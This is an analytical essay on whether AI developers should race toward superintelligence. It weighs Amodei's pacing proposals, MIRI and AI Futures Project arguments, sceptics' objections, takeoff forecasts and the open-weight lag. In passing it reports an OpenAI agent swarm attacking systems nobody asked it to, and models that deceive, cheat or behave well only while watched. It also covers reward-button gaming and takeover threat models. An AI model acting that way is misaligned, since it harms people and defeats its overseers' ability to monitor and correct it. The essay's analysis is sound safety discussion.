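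Amodei tries to influence other developers through what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a safety practice is affordable and others copy it to keep up. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He insists that "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one. He also admits that leading gives a company more influence but speeds up the whole field.

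The argument for joining a race as the lesser evil depends on the size of that side effect. Let r be the risk of extinction if one of the other developers finishes first, and s the smaller risk if the careful company does. Let q be the chance that the careful company finishes first if it takes part, and h the extra risk it adds by making everyone hurry. Taking part lowers the total risk only if

q(r − s) > h.

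A company that expects to win the race, and to be much safer than its rivals, has a good case for taking part. If MIRI is right that nobody can align a superintelligence with present methods, the risk is almost the same whoever wins, and the case fails. Amodei would add that a careful company also makes its rivals safer by setting an example they follow. Outsiders can't easily check a company's chance of winning, its safety advantage or its influence on rivals, and the people who estimate these for a company have reasons to think well of it.

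By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that being careful was no longer enough without slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

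He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and act in the world, so he thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to value extra time more now than three years ago. But it is open to MIRI's objection about the first critical try, since superintelligence may differ from today's models as much as today's models differ from those of 2023.

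Under his September plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The November essay turns the plan into proposals for legislation, including mandatory testing, government power to block dangerous models, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

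Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the danger worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This conflict of interest does not make Amodei wrong, but it is a reason to want someone else to decide whether Anthropic's models are safe enough, as he has proposed himself.

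### Where the two policies part

Both camps want AI to advance more slowly than it would if companies were left alone. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and calls the waiting period promising. Their serious disagreements are about how much slowing is needed and who has to take part.

Lifland understands Amodei to believe that slowing within the United States could make the risk very small, though Amodei does not say so outright. Amodei's September plan includes an agreement with China, but his November essay gives such an agreement little space. The AI Futures Project thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowing. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so the US could not slow down for long enough without losing its lead or reaching an agreement.

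This explains much of the dispute over whether one or two extra years would be enough. Amodei says they could greatly reduce the risk, and the AI Futures Project says they would not make it very small. Both statements are true in the invented example above, where two years of delay cut the risk of disaster from 67% to 33%. Someone who thinks alignment is probably a year or two from a solution will be content with Amodei's timetable. The AI Futures Project does not think that, even after allowing for the companies' plans to have AI speed up safety research.

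The proposed rules might not provide even that much time. Using its model of AI progress, the project estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the waiting period substantially, so the delay could end up being longer.

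The two sides also disagree about whether a pause is possible. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". When he and other executives called for a slowdown in September, Geo News's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, listed competition, the US government's reluctance and geopolitics among the obstacles. These obstacles are real, but they also hinder Amodei's plan, which needs the government's help before companies can legally coordinate some of the limits he wants. Whether a pause is feasible also depends partly on what the leading companies do. Governments have less reason to try for a pause if the head of one of those companies says it cannot happen.

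The claim that stopping AI development is undesirable is separate from the claim that it is infeasible, and would remain even if every government were willing to stop. Amodei gives three reasons for it: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The AI Futures Project would also change course on new evidence, but it starts from the opposite default and would hold back until there was high confidence that AI could be built safely.

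That difference matters most if Irving is right that the evidence will come too late. Amodei's rule would then let development continue into the danger, because nothing would have proved him wrong in time. Under the project's rule, people might wait many years for a proof of safety that never comes, and lose whatever AI would have given them. Anyone who takes Irving's 50% seriously should much prefer the mistake of waiting too long, provided that others can be persuaded to wait too. The case for staying at the front is strongest when others can't be persuaded to wait.

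### The national version

Governments often hear the same argument about countries instead of companies, that somebody will build superintelligence, so a democracy should build it first. The best-known version is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, so the United States and its allies could not let China reach it before them. He considered alignment unsolved but solvable, and thought a comfortable lead would give the Americans time to work on it, while a close race would not.

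Amodei holds a milder version, in which democracies protect their lead by limiting what they sell to China. In January 2026 he wrote that China was several years behind the US in making advanced chips in quantity, that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years, and that he saw no reason to boost China's AI industry during that time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His September plan therefore combines talks with China and continued export controls on it. Kokotajlo and Erdil, who disagree about much else, both told Patel that the US should stop antagonising China if it thinks it will need a treaty.

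A national lead can make a country safer if the country uses it to work on alignment, but it can also frighten everyone else. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a review of a strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that when one country is close to superintelligence, the power of everyone who is not developing it is threatened, whether or not human survival is. Rivals who believe this have good reason to speed up their own development or interfere with the leader's.

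The deeper objection, which MIRI makes about companies, is that an unaligned system would serve no country, whoever built it. Suppose that cutting safety work raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80% but lowers the chance that the first system is aligned, whoever builds it, from 60% to 40%. The country's chance of winning with an aligned system rises only from 30% to 32%, while its rival's falls from 30% to 8%. The chance of a system that nobody controls rises from 40% to 60%. On these invented figures, cutting safety work makes sense only for a country that considers defeat by its rival almost as bad as extinction.

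Some people feel that way about living under a foreign dictatorship, and the result of the calculation would change if going faster reduced safety by less. But the danger from an unaligned system is the same for both countries, so each has a selfish reason to accept a slower pace if the other does. Each would need a way to check that the other was keeping to the deal.

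## The view that the argument's premises fail

A critic of the race argument needs to refute only one of its five premises, and sceptics have challenged each of them. Some think AI will be fairly easy to align, while others think people will have time to cope even if it isn't. Most accept that AI could do enormous damage but deny that it probably will.

### Doubts that AI has overtaken (premise 1)

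The simplest way to reject the argument used to be to deny that human-level AI was coming. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, reviewed the record from 2023 to 2025 and found no AI system capable of sustained self-improvement. Yearly spending on AI research had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a well-known exam for language models, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. El Louadi concluded that companies were spending more for each gain and that nothing like an intelligence explosion was under way.

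This evidence carries little weight a year later. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had made two years of progress, at the earlier rate, in one year, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI help with writing code. The exam scores were a poor guide even in 2025, because a model that already answers most questions correctly has few points left to gain. El Louadi also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from the growing power of a few technology companies. That may be true, but the danger could still be real even if talking about it suits the industry.

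The other objections concern the goals a very capable system would have and how quickly it could change the world, so they would still apply even if human-level AI arrived next year.

### Where an AI's goals come from (premise 4)

Ben Goertzel was trying to build human-level AI when he attacked the "Scary Idea", so he did not doubt that it was possible. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, listed points the two seemed to agree on, including that AGI was likely this century, that it might be an existential risk, and that a good outcome would take careful effort. Goertzel did not dispute any of these points.

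In his 2010 essay for the IEET, Goertzel found it "reasonably plausible" that a mind picked at random would be unfriendly. But developers don't pick minds at random, and he expected them to pass on human values by interacting with an AI in real life. He also doubted that getting those values slightly wrong would be fatal, because human values already take many forms and have survived a great deal of change. But these forms are poor evidence of how far a machine's values could drift, since they all belong to humans, who have similar brains and need one another.

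Goertzel also hoped that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would make a system reluctant to crush other minds, though he was no surer of this than of the opposite. This hope bears on premise 5 as well. In the dialogue, he said that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse struck him as a "stupid" goal. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel's working definition of intelligence, achieving complex goals in complex environments, doesn't limit what those goals are, so he had already granted much of the orthogonality thesis.

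In *Reply to AIRisk*, Bill Hibbard (2006) called Yudkowsky's image of a galaxy covered in tiny smiling faces a contradiction, because the machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. In an email that June, he asked Yudkowsky to say whether learning by reward must produce a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness, and to test the claim on a stronger design. That machine would keep relearning how to recognise people and their emotions. It would count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so it would have no motive to kill unhappy people, and it would average happiness across people, so it would gain nothing simply by changing how many there were.

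Yudkowsky answered by email that he meant a failure of friendliness, and that telling two things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. Suppose the training data labels three smiling people as good and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars as bad. The machine later becomes superintelligent and sees some smiley faces, which it can easily tell from people. But "smiling people are good" and "anything with a smile is good" both fit all fifteen labels, and the new pictures don't show which rule the developers had in mind, however intelligent the machine is. Hibbard's stronger design, in which people's agreement corrects the machine's idea of happiness, has the same problem with agreement. The machine needs a rule for what counts as agreement, and tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might satisfy it.

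Yudkowsky was right about the logic, and Hibbard's charge of contradiction fails. But the example is so convincing because the machine has only fifteen pictures to learn from. A larger and more varied set of examples rules out more wrong answers. Neither man was discussing a machine like a language model, which learns from an enormous amount of human writing in which people constantly distinguish a smile from happiness and what somebody said from what they meant.

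### Whether alignment comes along with capability (premise 4)

In late 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1% in their essay "AI is easy to control". Steven Byrnes (2023) quotes the essay at length and disagrees with it in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose argue that parents and teachers can shape a child only from outside, with rewards, punishments and examples, yet most people turn out reasonably decent. Developers have more control, because they can adjust every connection in a neural network directly, reset a system's memory, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Pope and Belrose also expect training to remove a secret plot, because the network could use the same circuitry for something that improves its score.

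Much of their case depends on the order in which a network learns things. In an exchange below Nate Soares's reply to the essay, Pope argued that human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a system that grows steadily more capable would be aligned before it could destroy civilisation. If he is right, alignment arrives before human-level AI, and premise 4 is false.

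A commercial argument would also weaken premise 3. Customers want systems that do what they ask, so a company can't sell much capability without also making its models better at following instructions. Some work on alignment would then help a company win the race.

The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from being moved by it, as when a fraudster understands honesty very well. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, writes that nobody ever disputed that AI would be able to work out what humans want, and that the hard part is getting it to care. He compares present systems to squirrels trained to reproduce. The squirrels do this well and haven't invented birth control, but he thinks this is hardly evidence that much cleverer squirrels wouldn't. Pope replies that Soares skimmed the essay and missed its point, which was about the values a system acts on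 and not just the ones it knows about. He also rejects comparisons with evolution, on the grounds that it works too differently from machine learning for results in one to be a guide to the other.

Pope's answer meets the objection as Soares put it, but it needs evidence that training connects the system's decisions to human values rather than to something close to them. In the comments on Byrnes's essay, the alignment researcher Sam Marks gives an example. If raters press a thumbs-up button throughout training whenever they are happy with an answer, a system that knows about the button could come to value either the raters' happiness or the pressing of the button. Marks sees no reason to think the first is simpler to learn. Because raters make mistakes, a slightly different goal could score better than human values, so a system could learn human values early and still lose its attachment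 to them later.

Like raters, customers can reward only what they notice. They can usually tell whether a program runs, but they can't easily tell whether the system that wrote it would behave as well with nobody watching.

Marks agrees with much of the essay, including that developers have advantages over parents and that the comparison with evolution is faulty. He is very optimistic about systems not much smarter than the smartest humans and worries mainly about far smarter ones. Pope and Belrose's answer for those systems is that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, replied in the same comments that this works if each generation is aligned and can align its successor. It doesn't follow if developers have only kept each generation out of trouble by monitoring it, because a later generation might behave well only until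 its work became too hard for people to check.

Byrnes has two other objections. The first is that people might not use an easy solution if they had it. Somebody will build an AI that pursues a goal ruthlessly, whether to win a war, make a fortune or just see what happens. The second is that the essay's argument is based on today's language models, whereas Byrnes expects the most powerful systems to learn continually, as a brain does. The results of experiments on such a system would start to go out of date as soon as it learned anything new. Belrose denied that the case depends on language models. She said it holds as long as developers can adjust the network directly, and that they could let a system keep learning during the experiments and observe the effects.

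Events since 2023 have fit Pope and Belrose's view better than MIRI's writing would have led one to expect. Hubinger's praise for current models supports their view, though the attack by OpenAI's agents on outside computer systems counts against it. Neither settles what happens once AI exceeds human level, where the two camps disagree most.

More recently, Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticises a central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that an AI with motives quite alien to people could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter, and that developers could use its work to help make the next generation safe. On this view, developers have a much easier task than achieving full agreement with human values. MIRI would answer that the situation that matters most is the system's first real chance to take over,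 which is also the hardest to test in advance.

It is hard to justify an extinction risk as low as 1% solely on the grounds that alignment is easy. Someone certain of the other four premises would have to be 99% confident that alignment will be solved in time. Moderate doubts about all five premises lead to 1% more easily, since giving each premise a 40% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, also produces a risk of about 1% (0.4^5).

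### Learning from early systems (premises 2 and 4)

Goertzel also objected to the demand for proof, because he doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A mathematical proof applies to a real machine only if its assumptions about physics hold, and scientists have revised physics before. Nobody knows how to turn "friendly to humans" into a goal precise enough to prove anything about. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on affordable hardware will be partly unpredictable. He thought his own GOLEM design might make provable safety possible, but it needed far too much computing power to build. Waiting for proof might therefore mean waiting forever, while people died of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.

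This was a fair criticism of the Scary Idea as he stated it, but it does not apply to the current version of the argument, because Yudkowsky no longer asks for proof.

Goertzel proposed experiments in place of proof. Developers would build early systems, such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers, and study their ethics as well as their thinking. This work would produce a solid theory of how such systems behave. Humanity would then decide together whether to build superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

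The plan works only if there is some warning of trouble, so it depends on his doubts about a hard takeoff. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected AI to reach that level somewhat gradually. Sceptics still make this kind of argument. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, thinks self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, and Naam (2026) argues along similar lines in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

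Sixteen years later, developers have built early systems on a far larger scale than Goertzel probably expected, and researchers are experimenting on them. Researchers have not produced the solid theory, and companies are building the next systems anyway. Goertzel said in the same essay that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, so a pause is an odd option to include. Competition also makes it less likely that anyone will stop to choose between the options.

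### Institutions set the pace (premise 2)

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the most developed current case against premise 2 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they object to treating it as something like a separate species.

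Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They also ask how testing could become faster. Still, if most fields have delays of this kind, the first company with human-level AI can't remake the world before anyone reacts. Kapoor and colleagues would use the time to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. They regard alignment as only one defence among many. They think the heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics both wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

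They concede that AI might automate AI research, and they want to measure how close it is to doing so. So far they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks.

Their main evidence is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an AI agent the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. The agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and further computing power for experiments. The papers' human authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without help and proposed much the same lines of research as the authors had. But it tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, answered criticism by adding caveats, and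 left more than half of the model budget unspent. The authors gave its papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with a different company's model, it failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers is a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. But another group found a similar gap by a different method. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

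These results are good evidence that AI could not yet run its own research in the summer and autumn of 2026, but weak evidence about 2027. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan sets the agents' weaknesses aside because developers might soon overcome them. He argues that AI can take over any task people understand well enough to specify, but that the work between those tasks is hard to specify and will still need humans. He cites software as a precedent. At many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

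Narayanan's most important concession is that control could break down without those humans. He calls the human bottleneck essential for staying in control, and his concern is "full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement in which AI runs the whole process of building better AI. He thinks governments should regulate that closed loop rather than computing power or superintelligence. People who fear a takeover worry about the same event, but Narayanan doesn't accept that it would lead to superintelligence, because he expects limits outside the AI system to hold it back even then.

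The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that institutions mainly slow down those who work through them. A drug company has to wait for a regulator, but a thief doesn't need anyone's approval to steal a password. An unaligned system seeking power would look for the routes with the fewest delays. Resilience is a partial answer, because a well-defended target is harder to attack however capable the attacker is. But the same institutional delays that slow AI's effects also slow the building of defences.

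Their argument also covers AI's effects on society better than what happens inside an AI company. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace with human researchers still involved. A developer can therefore go much faster without fully automating its research, and if the remaining humans limit its speed, a rival gains by removing them from the process first. In a passage Narayanan quotes with approval, OpenAI writes that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening, and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". Whether OpenAI would keep to that if a competitor went ahead is a question about premise 3.

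## Whether the first developer to arrive decides the outcome

Premise 2 of the race argument, that the first to arrive decides the outcome for everyone, can mean that the first developer might gain control of the world or that the first system might. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that a state with superintelligence might end the present order, in which no power rules all the others, and put itself at the top. But a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch".

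Either one would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on everyone else. Who ends up holding it depends on whether the system is aligned:

| | Leading system obeys its developer | Leading system is unaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Large lead** | One developer can impose its will | One system can impose its will |
| **Small lead** | Several developers share power | Several powerful systems exist, and some or all may be unaligned |

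The belief that the winning developer will rule explains why people race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The extinction argument depends instead on an unaligned system that nobody can stop, because a developer who could control its system could tell it not to kill anyone.

A large lead is the simplest way for an unaligned system to become unstoppable, but it may not be the only way. If the leading developers use similar methods that fail for similar reasons, a close race would produce several unaligned systems instead of one. To refute premise 2, a critic has to show that people could still contain the first unaligned system, for example with comparable systems that they do control.

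### How months become years

AI companies improve their models partly by using more computing power and partly by finding better methods. Once AI can do some of the research, a company finds better methods sooner. It uses them to train a better model, which does more of the research, and the next improvement comes sooner still. A rival that hasn't reached this stage still does its research at human speed.

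Suppose two developers are six months apart. While both work at the normal pace, the leader is ahead by six months of normal progress. Then the leader's AI makes its progress ten times faster. The rival reaches the same stage six months later, by which time the leader has made 60 months of normal progress. If the rival now speeds up tenfold as well, it still doesn't catch up. It remains six months behind on the calendar and five years behind in ability. At a steady pace,

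gap in ability = length of lead × pace of progress,

which gives the following gaps, measured in normal progress:

| Pace of progress | Lead of six months | Lead of three months |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 3 months |
| Twice normal | 1 year | 6 months |
| Ten times normal | 5 years | 2.5 years |

Five years is a lot in AI. Five years before December 2026, ChatGPT did not exist.

A tenfold speedup is a common benchmark in this debate. Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps growing and nobody agrees to slow down. But making researchers ten times faster would not make AI progress ten times faster. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starting from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as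 they used to.

Better methods are only one source of progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that discovery has sped up by a factor of two to three, which takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises the labour estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She compares this to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold speed-up.

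By the same arithmetic, a tenfold pace would require methods to improve roughly 15 to 19 times as fast. That would take about 200 to 360 times as much labour, and more once the easy discoveries run out. AI might supply that much, since developers can copy it and run it quickly. But the square-root formula assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce computing power. If some step can't go faster, it limits how much the whole process can speed up. For example, if writing code takes half of a researcher's time and only the coding speeds up, output can never more than double.

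A developer with a large lead in ability would also have to turn it into power over others. Rendall and colleagues report fears that AI could find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such plans, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Others expect spies to steal the leader's advances before the leader gains much from them.

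These objections are stronger against the claim that a developer would take control than against the claim that an unaligned system would. Nuclear deterrence works on governments because they have cities to lose, and it is not clear what anyone could threaten an unaligned system with. If a spy steals such a system, a second country then has an unaligned system too.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

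The best-known dispute about whether one AI project could outpace the rest of the world was between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, on a blog in late 2008. MIRI later published it as a book (Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). "Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns tools useful for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance.

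The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never came close to displacing anyone, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped them much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

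Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wide if early wins make later ones easier, if success depends on a few crucial choices, or if the winner can easily seize something valuable and defend it. It tends to be narrow if competitors can learn from one another's work, use common standards and buy what they need from each other. The gap seems to have been wide for life on Earth, since our form of life left no trace of any other. Farming and industry spread their gains much more widely. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought it was a good sign for the future.

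Yudkowsky accepted the list but added to it. His most important addition was what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought recursivity and the way advantages accumulate together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also pointed out that a good design can have many users, whereas an AI that seized poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs off them. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would accumulate advantages any faster than human teams with tools.

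Eighteen years later, Engelbart looks like a weaker precedent. His tools helped people work but did not do the research for them, so his small team still lacked the thousands of small insights it needed. A company whose AI does research can produce many of those insights itself. But AI developers learn a great deal from one another, as Hanson expected, and no company has yet gained a large lead.

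Hanson also argued more about who would dominate than about whether people would be safe. During the debate he used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate, and Yudkowsky objected. To Yudkowsky, a single mind far stronger than all others could be Friendly if it did not kill people or order them about. Conversely, power could be spread over a hundred firms whose systems all have harmful goals. Spreading the gains protects people only if some of those firms can control their systems.

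### Years of roughly human-level AI

A second objection concerns how long AI would stay near human level. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* that once AI can do a task at all, it very soon far surpasses people at it. Critics replied in 2025 that AI systems were mediocre or merely good for years at chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming. Someone involved in the piece conceded that the claim was exaggerated but defended the narrower point that people underestimate superhuman AI because they wrongly think skilled humans are close to the best performance possible.

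If AI systems about as good as people at programming, AI research and computer security exist for several years before superintelligence, people could use them to secure computers, watch newer systems for misbehaviour and help with alignment research. One critic estimated that a three-year period like this would make an AI takeover about three times less likely, and complained that an argument for near-certain disaster should not leave it out.

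The reply was that gradual progress does not remove MIRI's "first critical try". What people learn from weaker AI systems still has to hold the first time a system is powerful enough to cause human extinction, whether AI takes a day or a decade to reach that point. Having many such systems with different owners doesn't help either.

The critics agreed that the lessons might not carry over, but they denied that this made failure likely. They argued that a machine built in America usually works in Australia even though nobody has tested it there, so anyone who predicts failure has to say which difference matters. Deliberate deception is one difference both sides could name. Several years of experience with roughly human-level systems could teach developers a great deal if the systems don't try to deceive them or are bad at it, but would give them false confidence if the systems are good at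 it.

The dragon comparison therefore shows that a slow takeoff is not enough for safety, but speed still matters. A long window gives people more chances to notice a problem and stop, and gives defenders better tools. So someone who expects a window of several years should give premise 2 a lower probability than someone who expects a few months.

### Forecasts of the takeoff

AI researchers as a group have been undecided about a fast takeoff. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked people who had published at leading AI venues what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They defined this as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than this report's definition of human-level AI. About 280 to 300 people answered each question.

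| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 60% |
| The intelligence-explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% |

The argument in the last row is that technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years if AI does nearly all research and development. The answers had barely changed since 2016. The typical researcher did not expect a takeoff within two years but thought there was a real chance of one.

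The strict definition makes these figures hard to apply to the race argument. AI could take over AI research well before it could do every job more cheaply than people, so some or most of the takeoff might come before the survey's two years begin. The questions are also about technology as a whole. Even if progress were explosive, a dozen companies could share in it, and Hanson could still be right about who benefits.

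The AI Futures Project, whose case for a pause rests partly on such forecasts, tracks narrower milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually every task. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project member who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

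On this forecast, AI could go from automating AI research to outdoing top experts at nearly everything in about a year or less. That would leave much less time than MIRI's critics had hoped for.

The main reason for the change was the METR estimate. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's assumptions. When they kept only the model runs that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they added an estimate of how small the effect had been in May. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends in a straight line, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

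Several of the methods start from data about Anthropic, including its staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them, so the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The METR study was unusually thorough. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on it, examined data on unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

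Outsiders can't check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers go faster. If that is right, the company's lead depends partly on secrets, as Yudkowsky would expect. Those secrets would also be worth stealing, as Hanson would expect.

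Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusions, including that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He notes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest one sudden jump in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that its internal models rule this out. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

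The project's forecasts have also moved in both directions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by another member of the team, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing its "AI 2027" scenario. The post describes the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. By early 2026 Kokotajlo did not expect even programming to be fully automated until late 2029, but he moved that date up to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Forecasts that move by a year or more within a few months can't settle whether the takeoff will last one year or four, even if revising them in response to evidence is sensible.

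### How far behind the followers are

The gap between developers is easier to measure than the speed of a future takeoff. One common measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

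Other estimates are similar. Mozilla estimated in a report that China's open-weight models were about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity lag may matter more here than the general one, because both an AI trying to seize computers and the people defending them would need cybersecurity skills.

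The leading closed models are often closer still. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Moonshot's model scored 55 on another index when it launched in October. The best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 53, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

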